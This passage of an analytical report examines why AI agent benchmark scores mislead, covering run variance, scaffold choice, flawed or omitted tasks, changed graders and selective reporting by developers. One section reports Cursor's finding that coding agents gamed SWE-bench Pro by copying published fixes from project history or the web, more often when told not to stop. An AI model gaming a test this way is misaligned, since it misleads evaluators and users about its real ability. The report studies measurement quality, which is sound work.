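Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages in Paginator, a component of the web framework Django. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at zero temperature produced the same first 93 tokens. Then the output continued with a plan to "search" for the component in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. The first run looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole folder, found the right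 place and solved the task.

Small differences between runs have more time to grow on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that one model scored 0 in one run of a task and 0.679 in another, although both runs started from the same state. The example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such swings are.

Repeated runs reduce this luck. The number of runs each model needs is

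n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run and d is the difference the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a tester needs nine runs per model to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Five runs, a common choice, can reliably detect a difference of about 2.7 points.

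The models in this experiment solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks. The best current models solve nearly all of them, which leaves less room for luck. Gupta and colleagues measured Claude Opus 5 at 96.6% on SWE-bench Verified. At that score, the standard deviation of a single run can't exceed

√( 0.966 × 0.034 / 500 ) = 0.008, or 0.8 points.

Luck matters more on newer benchmarks, which tend to have fewer tasks and lower scores.

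Chance variation can also be mistaken for the effect of a setting. When Epoch AI repeated its GPQA Diamond test with identical settings, the scores varied about as much as when it changed the prompt and temperature. The prompts differed in small ways, such as whether they included an instruction to think step by step, and Epoch AI believes such wording usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests.

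With the same scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. For Devstral 2, the difference was only 0.3 points. An evaluator that sets every model to the same temperature could therefore put some of them at a serious disadvantage.

### What a central evaluator can control

Central testing is most useful for controlling hardware differences, because one organisation can run every model on the same machines, with the same limits and the same rule for failed trials. Common rules can make self-run tests more consistent, but they have to specify how limits are enforced as well as what the limits are. Buchanan and colleagues point out that container services enforce memory limits differently, so two developers could both follow Terminal-Bench's figures and still give their agents different amounts of memory.

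Chance variation between trials affects a central evaluator's scores as much as a developer's. Either can reduce its effect by paying for more trials.

Model access is usually harder for the central evaluator than for a developer, which can reserve servers more easily. The evaluator usually shares servers with paying customers and has to accept the provider's request limits. Epoch AI found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, and new models often have bugs that providers fix over the following weeks. Independent scores are most useful at launch, when these faults are most likely to lower them.

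Using the developer's own service avoids many of the faults. But Epoch AI notes that, for open-weight models, these services often protect data less well than other providers do. An evaluator with secret questions may therefore have to choose between a more reliable score and a lower risk of contamination.

Evaluators often check a provider by trying to reproduce a known score. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the evaluator less independent if the score came from the developer. An evaluator that looks for errors until its result rises to match the developer's score will fix real faults, but it will also stop too early whenever luck raises its result to an inflated score. The evaluator could avoid this by testing the provider on one benchmark and publishing its first valid result on another.

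Developers have the same problems when they test a rival's model, since they too are outsiders. When the right interface is disputed, a central evaluator can publish results for each option. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for example, gives one score with the standard harness and another with a version that preserves the model's reasoning.

### Anthropic's three-point rule

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allocation and a separate, higher kill limit for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in resource use but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the guaranteed allocation met both conditions. Other benchmarks may need a different multiple, so Anthropic wants testers to report the one they used. It also suggests running tests at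 several times of day and on several days. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it used the threefold limit and ran 5 to 15 trials per task, in batches at different times.

As a rule of thumb, Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of any lead below 3 percentage points until they know that both tests used the same configuration. The figure comes from adding the variation in Terminal-Bench scores across the moderate range of memory limits, just under 2 points, to the 1 to 2 points that ordinary confidence intervals already cover. Adding them makes sense because a tighter memory limit can lower a score however many trials the tester runs.

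Three points is too low a bar for many published comparisons. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with five trials each, and with Miller's spread of difficulty, a difference would have to exceed

1.96 × √( 2 × (1/6) / 445 ) = 0.054, or 5.4 points,

to be significant, even if both testers used identical hardware. They would need 16 trials per task to bring this down to 3 points. The rule also assumes moderate memory limits. It doesn't allow for one tester removing the limits altogether, which was worth 6 points in Anthropic's experiment, or for an interface that discards the model's reasoning.

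When the configurations match, a smaller lead can be meaningful. If one evaluator ran two models 25 times each on SWE-bench Verified under the same conditions, a difference of about 1 point would be enough to show that one model did better on those 500 tasks.

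## Whether every model should be tested with the same agent software

Two testers with identical machines still have to choose a scaffold. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. (Epoch AI writes "11%" and "15%", but probably means percentage points.) These are the largest differences, so two ordinary scaffolds would usually give closer scores.

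An evaluator can run every model with the same agent software, or scaffold. This prevents companies from gaining an advantage by having better engineers work on their scaffolds, but the shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. If each developer chooses its own scaffold, the score shows what the product can do, but a high score could be due to the model or to the scaffold.

Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, and leading products, such as Claude Code, for measuring what the best agents can do. It warns that testers who customise a scaffold for each model may end up tuning it to raise the score on a single benchmark.

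### Models trained for a particular setup

The main objection to testing every model with the same agent software is that models learn to work with particular software during training. A coding model may have been trained with one set of commands for searching and editing files. If a tester gives it different commands, it may format them wrongly or overlook a useful one. The test then partly measures how well the model handles unfamiliar tools.

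In Mavrin's work on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the model tried to call tools that its prompt did not list. This is direct evidence that models have preferred tools, but it doesn't show how many points the model would lose with other tools.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about memory. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and with a summary once the conversation gets too long. In July 2026, the official software for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles discarded the reasoning after every action and, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest messages without summarising them. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

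According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that disadvantaged OpenAI's models. If it had, the test was not neutral even though every model had the same setup.

A model may do better with its developer's scaffold for reasons besides training. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed more time, they found that much of Codex's advantage over Terminus-2 for GPT-5.4 had come from speed.

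The right scaffold also depends on who will use the score. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT or Codex gets OpenAI's setup, so a test with that setup is the most informative for them. A business that builds its own agent may need different tools, and a model that works well only with its developer's software is a worse product for that business. A test with an unfamiliar scaffold could expose this weakness.

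### The same model at 70% and 100%

In September 2026 ARC Prize decided to report two kinds of score for ARC-AGI-3. Its standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward notes they choose to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, such as keeping the hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize calls both of these "harnesses", but they differ in the scaffold.

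The choice of agent software still matters for the newest models. ARC Prize's *Results* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a score of 100% in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. In the table below, the standard scores come from Faisal and the adapter scores come from ARC Prize. ARC Prize's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score too, because it is far above the model's standard score.

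| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by 2 with the adapter. The adapter scores are poor evidence about which model is better, because all three are close to the maximum. ARC Prize also bases each score on a single run. The standard scores still separate the models clearly, but some of the gap may reflect how well each model works without its usual memory.

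The scaffold can also change how much reasoning effort affects the score. With the standard harness, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, ARC Prize measured scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels. A tester who used only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to solve these puzzles, although it needs hardly any with the adapter.

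ARC Prize's comparison with people also depends on the setup. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, when run with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Mixing the two setups can exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. The July score came from the official setup that discarded reasoning, and the September score came from the adapter. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, so the gain was about 55 points if that harness had not changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in its headline. The adapter added 37 points to Astra's score, but the improvement between models was probably larger.

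### What a developer's setup may include

If developers can use any harness they choose, it could contain much of the solution. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's builders had supplied a strategy that worked only for puzzles they knew. ARC Prize gave this as a reason for keeping such harnesses off its official leaderboard, where it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than the programmers'.

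François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has suggested allowing "general-purpose API settings available to all API users" but not harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", according to Noqta. The adapter meets this standard because any customer can use the same memory features.

Tools that the model builds for itself are a harder case. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. No one gave Astra the strategy, but it had help that ARC Prize's human testers did not. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

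### Separating the model from the scaffold

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often changing the scaffold would reorder the models. It analysed 29,923 trials from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which had grown since its launch to 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, with tasks including web browsing, programming and customer service. The study counts one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. It also analysed a smaller collection, the Harbor Index, with nine models and four scaffolds.

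They used generalizability theory, a statistical method for measuring how much a test score depends on the conditions of the test. In an essay exam, a strict marker who takes five points off every essay doesn't change the order of the students, but a marker who happens to like one student's style does. Similarly, a scaffold can help all models equally or favour some of them.

For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues described a model's chance of solving a task in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 73% chance has log-odds of 1. They split the log-odds into seven parts:

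log-odds = average + task + model + scaffold + (model × task) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

The task part is low for a hard task, and the scaffold part is high for a scaffold that helps every model. The model part stays the same for a given model across all tasks and scaffolds. The parts in brackets are interactions, such as the model × scaffold interaction, which is the extra amount a particular model gains or loses with a particular scaffold.

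The method estimates the variance of each part, which measures how much that part differs from case to case. A further variance, called the residual, covers both luck and effects specific to one combination of model, task and scaffold. Hardy and colleagues could not separate the two because the leaderboard rarely has more than one trial of the same combination. In this kind of statistical model, the residual is always π²/3, or about 3.29.

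The reliability of a ranking of models is then

R = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(residual)/(t × s) ]

where V is a variance, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. R runs from 0 to 1. It equals the squared correlation between the models' measured standing and the standing they would have on average over all similar tasks and scaffolds. The formula leaves out the general effects of tasks and scaffolds because all the models face the same ones. A hard task lowers every score, just as the strict marker does, without changing the order.

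### A worked example

Suppose that the variance is 1 for models, 0.5 for the model × scaffold interaction, 1 for the model × task interaction and 3.29 for the residual. These numbers are invented. An evaluator that runs 100 tasks with one scaffold gets

R = 1 / (1 + 1/100 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/100) = 0.65.

If the evaluator adds more and more tasks, the second and fourth terms shrink towards zero, but the 0.5 stays. Even endless tasks would give only

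R = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

With four scaffolds and the original 100 tasks, the evaluator gets

R = 1 / (1 + 1/100 + 0.5/4 + 3.29/400) = 0.87.

If the effects follow a normal distribution, two models picked at random are ranked correctly about 80% of the time when R is 0.65, and 88% of the time when R is 0.87.

Running 100 tasks with each of four scaffolds takes four times as many trials as running them with one. An evaluator could instead keep the total at 100 trials by running 25 tasks with each scaffold. R would then be 0.83, still much better than with 100 tasks on one scaffold.

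### How reliable real rankings are

Hardy and colleagues estimated that the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine real benchmarks. Two models picked at random would be ranked in the right order about 63% of the time on the least reliable benchmark and 87% on the most reliable, compared with 50% by chance. The lowest value was for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, where adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding tasks alone would not raise reliability by more than about 0.10 on any of the benchmarks.

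Rankings of fixed systems were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. A system is a model together with one particular scaffold, such as Claude Opus in Claude Code. When comparing systems, the scaffold's contribution can be counted as part of the result. The only remaining sources of error are the choice of tasks and the residual, and adding tasks reduces both.

The example can show both results at once. Suppose that the general scaffold effect has a variance of 0.5 and the task × scaffold interaction a variance of 1, and that each model comes with its own scaffold, picked at random. With 100 tasks, the reliability for ranking systems is

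(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / [ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) + (1 + 1 + 3.29)/100 ] = 0.97.

If a reader uses the same scores to rank the models, only the first 1 in the numerator is relevant, and the reliability falls to 0.49. The scores would then be a poor guide to which company had trained the better model, although they would still be excellent for deciding which product to buy.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the ranking from one scaffold matches the ranking from another on the same tasks. This measure, which they call inter-scaffold reliability, ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results with code. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web of 0.004 to 0.577.

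A model can also get the same total score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks with each. Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depended more on the scaffold than on the model. They found no sign that either mattered more for general strength across all tasks. Comparing two models task by task therefore works best if both used the same scaffold.

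### Limits of the study

Measuring how well a model suits a scaffold requires running the same model with several scaffolds, and some benchmarks have little such data. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, the leaderboard had 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so just one model had run with both. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, only two of 24 models had run with more than one scaffold. For these benchmarks, the estimated interaction between model and scaffold must depend heavily on the study's statistical assumptions. CORE-Bench Hard, with 34 models and 56 combinations, provides much better evidence.

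Reliability also depends on which models are compared. The 54 on the leaderboard include the same models at high and minimal reasoning effort, which are easy to tell apart. Comparing only the best few models is harder. In the worked example, reducing only the variance between models, from 1 to 0.25, lowers reliability with one scaffold and 100 tasks from 0.65 to 0.32. Hardy and colleagues advise estimating reliability again whenever the set of models changes.

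The formula also treats the scaffolds in the data as a sample from a larger population. A model's average over that population would include scaffolds that no sensible customer would choose. If the best scaffolds suit most models fairly well, these estimates understate the stability of the rankings that customers care about.

Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.75 for ranking models with tasks from all nine benchmarks, compared with 0.44 for the same number of tasks from only one. They also project that using all nine would cost less for the same reliability. Their combined estimate, which adjusts for tasks and scaffolds, agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a plain average of scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

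### What a common scaffold cannot remove

If a central evaluator tests every model with the same scaffold, the scaffold's general effect on scores drops out of the comparison. In the worked example, this raises the reliability of the model ranking to 0.65, from 0.49 when each model's scaffold is chosen at random.

But the interaction between model and scaffold remains. If the evaluator's scaffold suits Claude better than GPT, it will favour Claude on every task and in every trial. More trials would shrink the error bars without correcting the ranking, and a second evaluator using the same scaffold would repeat the mistake. Central testing can therefore produce a precise, repeatable ranking that is wrong about which model is better in general.

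Letting developers choose their own scaffolds may be less harmful than the 0.49 suggests, because they don't choose at random. If every developer picks a scaffold that suits its model, every model benefits, and some of the interaction cancels out. But the scaffolds still differ in quality, and a company with more engineers can probably build a better one.

### Publishing two scores

The May 2026 proposal for central testing would have the evaluator run a shared setup and, if a developer asks, the developer's own as well. ARC Prize now does something similar. Publishing both scores is better than publishing either alone, because a buyer who plans to use the developer's product can look at the score from the developer's setup, and a researcher comparing models can look at the score from the shared one. A large difference between the two also shows that the result depends on the software. With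 only the adapter scores, readers would not know that Gemini 4 Argon loses almost half its score without its developer's memory features.

Publishing two scores also lets companies choose which one to advertise. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. ARC Prize's policy is to label each result with the harness used, but people often drop the label when they repeat a score. AI evaluators could require companies to name the harness whenever they quote a score, much as MLPerf requires them to say when the results they compare come from different divisions.

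Adding the developer's setup doesn't solve the statistical problem, though. Codex would run only with OpenAI's models and Claude Code only with Anthropic's, so nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model, a better scaffold or a better match between them. To separate these effects, an evaluator has to run the same models with at least two common scaffolds. In the worked example, running 50 tasks with each of two scaffolds, instead of 100 tasks with one, raises the reliability of the model ranking from 0.65 to 0.77 with the same number of trials. The evaluator could then publish the result from the developer's setup separately and leave it out of the model ranking.

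## Who reports flaws in a benchmark and who changes its tasks

Flawed tasks can produce misleading scores even when two testers use the same scaffold and hardware. Flaws can make scores too low, as when a test fails correct solutions, or too high, as when a test passes unfinished work. A developer has an incentive to find the flaws that lower its score but not the ones that raise it.

Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Half of these fail every solution and half pass every solution. A model that can solve 70% of sound tasks will solve 280 of the 400 sound ones and pass 50 flawed ones, for a score of 66%. If the model's developer reports only the tasks that fail everything, and the benchmark's owners remove them, the score rises to 330 out of 450, or 73%. If someone instead reports only the tasks that pass everything, and the owners remove those, the score falls to 62%. The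 owners have to remove both kinds to get the correct figure of 70%.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI has published audits of two coding benchmarks on which it was competing. The first appeared in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). From the 500 tasks, OpenAI picked 138 that its o3 model had failed at least some of the time in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

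They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. For one of these tasks, the programmers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

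This sample was bound to favour flaws that lower scores. If a test accepts unfinished work, o3 would probably have passed it every time, and OpenAI would not have picked the task. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't check the other 362. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

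Researchers with no model to promote can miss the same kind of flaw. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong at Stanford looked for questions that unusually many models got wrong, then used a language model to decide which ones people should check. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that 84% of the questions they flagged across nine benchmarks had real flaws. One grader expected "$5" and marked "5 dollars" wrong. Correcting one benchmark moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. The method is efficient, but it won't flag a question that every model passes for a bad reason.

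OpenAI also disclosed evidence against its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which software version had introduced the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from the task's ID alone.

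This disclosure suggests that developers don't report only the flaws that hurt them. But it did little to weaken OpenAI's position relative to its rivals, whose models had the same problem. Opus 4.5 had the top score on SWE-bench Verified at the time. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, for which AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists self-reported scores of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Opus 4.5.

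Later scores support OpenAI's concern about contamination. OpenAI had described the 82 flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. By September 2026, Vals AI had measured Claude Opus 5 at 97%, or about 485 of the 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of those tasks may have been easier than OpenAI thought. Otherwise, the model must have guessed details that the issues left out, or learned them in training.

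### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's second audit, in July, was less one-sided. A program screened all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and flagged 286 for closer review. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken tasks.

Tests that pass incomplete work made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Such tests inflate every company's score, including OpenAI's. It was also embarrassing for OpenAI to withdraw the recommendation it had made less than five months earlier.

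The audit may still have missed many lenient tests. The screening program relied partly on records of failed attempts, and the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks it hadn't flagged. An outsider who audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude found that lenient tests were the most common flaw. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one task is to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another task, the original programmers made a mistake that the tests require, so correct code fails.

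The outsider posted this audit the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Someone else later audited the full set and concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. They reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

OpenAI published its own audit on July 8. It released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The new model scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *GPT-5.6* (Willison, 2026) suggests that this may help explain why OpenAI criticised the benchmark when it did.

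The flaws were real, whatever the reason for the timing. Outsiders had found many of them without OpenAI's help. Artificial Analysis had also dropped SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June because some models were copying published solutions. That change also helped OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5 with Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, which scored 73. But Artificial Analysis had no model of its own in the ranking.

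OpenAI's motive matters more for the flaws that go unreported. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been 15 points ahead, OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish an audit that week.

### Leaving tasks out

Developers also change a benchmark by running only part of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives a score for 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and lists the 23 that OpenAI left out. Anthropic once used 489 tasks, and Epoch AI uses 484.

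If a model solves 380 of the 477 tasks, its reported score is 79.7%. On all 500, it would score 76.0% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 80.6% if it solved them all. In general,

reported score − full score = (m / n) × (p − q)

where m is the number of missing tasks, n is the full number, p is the reported score and q is the score the model would have got on the missing tasks. If the model would have solved 60% of the missing 23, the reported score is

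(23 / 500) × (79.7 − 60) = 0.9 points

too high. Leaving out tasks of average difficulty makes no difference.

Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves every other task and none of the 16. The real effect is probably much smaller, because models had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once in earlier leaderboard runs.

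The reason for leaving tasks out matters more than the number left out. OpenAI dropped tasks whose known solutions didn't reliably pass on its machines, a rule that doesn't depend on how its model performed. If a developer instead dropped 23 tasks its model had failed, that would inflate its score from 76.0% to 79.7%.

Because OpenAI named the tasks it left out, anyone with a rival model's results for each task can recalculate its score on the same 477 and make a fair comparison. OpenAI didn't do this itself, and its results table includes only OpenAI models. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI had all left out different tasks, they would still have 450 in common.

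### Changing how tasks work

Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 cybersecurity challenges in the Cybench benchmark because of limits in its infrastructure, according to *Cybench*, a third-party summary of results from one of the company's system cards. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35, so each would score between 87.5% and 100% on the full set. The chart compares only Claude models, so Anthropic had no rivals' scores to recompute.

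In August 2025, OpenAI changed the grader on MultiChallenge, a test of whether models follow instructions through a long conversation. OpenAI said the standard grader, GPT-4o, often misjudged answers, and that o3-mini did better on the samples it inspected. It used o3-mini to grade all eight of its own models in the table but did not regrade any rival models, so GPT-5's score of 69.6% is not comparable with a rival's score from the standard grader.

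Both changes may have been sensible, but the companies that made them were also testing their own products. Outside researchers, by contrast, repaired the customer service test TAU-bench. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking rules in the test's airline tasks, and some of the retail tasks told the agent to charge "the credit card" of a customer who had several. The researchers corrected both sets and released them as τ-Bench Verified.

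The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known flaws, including wrong answers and contradictory rules. The leaderboard also has results for a cleaned set of the other 26, so readers can see how much the flaws affect each model.

Removing tasks makes a score less precise. For a model that solves 60% of the tasks, the standard error rises from 6.9 points with 50 tasks to 9.6 with 26. Repairing flawed tasks, as the SABER team did, avoids this loss of precision but requires someone to decide what the right answer is.

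### Taking away access to published answers

The public tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from real software projects, so the original fixes are often available online. An agent with internet access, or with a full copy of the project's history, may find a fix and copy it. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, tested how much such copying raises scores.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor had an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, without showing it which ones had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix. Cursor then removed the project history, restricted internet access and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

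Opus 4.8 Max could evidently have solved most of these tasks without the published fix. Attempts in which it retrieved a fix accounted for about 55 points of its score, but its score fell by only 14 points when it had no access to the fixes.

Copied fixes may also explain how models pass broken tasks. Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 637 tasks, but OpenAI's engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so it must have passed at least 155 that they considered broken. Lenient tests can account for about 69 of these. Many of the others probably had tests that required details missing from the instructions, and the published fix would have contained those details.

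The size of the drop depends on Cursor's setup. The models looked for published fixes more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping. Cursor also used old copies of the test environments, made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later project history. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation, so some of the lost points may have come from legitimate work.

Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code. But it also reported that its own model, Composer, lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, and said it doesn't consider Composer's standard score reliable. Cursor would have left this out if it only wanted to make its model look good.

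Cursor's scores also show why a developer might not want to be the only one blocking these shortcuts. The table gives Opus 4.8 Max's lead over Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Pro under each combination of rules.

| | Composer tested with access (74.7) | Composer tested without access (54.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus tested with access (87.1) | +12.4 | +33.1 |
| Opus tested without access (73.0) | −1.7 | +19.0 |

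If only Anthropic blocked access to the answers, Opus would appear slightly worse than Composer, although it is 19 points better when neither model can look them up. If only Cursor blocked access, Composer would trail Opus by 33 points instead of 12. Each company therefore looks better if it leaves access open, whatever the other does.

Companies sometimes accept lower scores anyway. Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's published score after finding unintended answers, and probably gained some trust by saying so. But readers who see only two numbers in a table can't tell which company was stricter. If the benchmark's owners or a central evaluator set a common rule, stricter companies are no longer at a disadvantage.

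Without such a rule, outsiders may discover the problem only after a score has spread. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, helped by solutions left in the project history. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* credits an outside developer with finding the mistake, but the model had attracted a lot of attention in its first few days.

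### Choosing which benchmarks to show

A developer can avoid an unfavourable benchmark by leaving it out of the launch announcement. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 releases in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, the 2025 AIME, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

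The developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A developer that writes a benchmark knows the tasks better than its rivals do, and may choose tasks that suit the product it wants to sell. But a developer is sometimes the first to need a test for a new ability.

The count can't measure how often companies hide bad results, because outsiders don't know which other benchmarks the companies ran. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, which often contain more results than the announcement. Some of the variety has an innocent cause, since companies drop old benchmarks when scores get close to 100%. OpenAI highlighted Terminal-Bench 2.1 when it previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also published the model's poor score on SWE-bench Pro.

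A developer can create a lead by choosing which results to report, even if every score is accurate. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores on each benchmark is due to chance, with a standard error of 2.5 points. If one developer reports only the five results that most favour its model, that model will appear to lead by about 3 points on average. The bias would be larger if the models had different strengths, because the developer could choose benchmarks that suit its own model.

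Developers sometimes influence central evaluators too. The Center for AI Safety partly followed developers when it moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, which they were switching to at the time.

Reports of flaws may have little effect on which benchmarks companies use. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues collected mentions of this benchmark, and more than 60% of them came after FutureHouse's finding. Stanford's Koyejo found that most benchmark owners agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but they were often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

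### Why a fixed public test can mislead developers

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks can encourage developers to neglect whatever it doesn't measure. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), describe this mathematically as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that is useful to society, which they write as

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

Here θ is the model, f(θ) is its performance on task f, and μ(f) is how much that task matters, with the weights adding up to 1. The sum covers every task that matters, but the evaluator knows only some of them, and the developer may know others.

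The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains its model, and the evaluator then publishes the score. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those and gains nothing by working on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee the best model for society if the set leaves anything out.

They suggest that the evaluator instead draw a task at random from a private set. The developer then has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, including ones the evaluator doesn't have.

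Suppose that coding and customer service matter equally, and that performance on each is the square root of the share of effort that the developer spends on it. These numbers are invented. If the test is public and covers only coding, the developer spends all its effort there. It scores 1 on coding and 0 on customer service, which gives society an average of 0.5. If the test is private and the developer thinks that either subject is equally likely, it divides its effort equally and the average rises to

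(√0.5 + √0.5) / 2 = 0.71.

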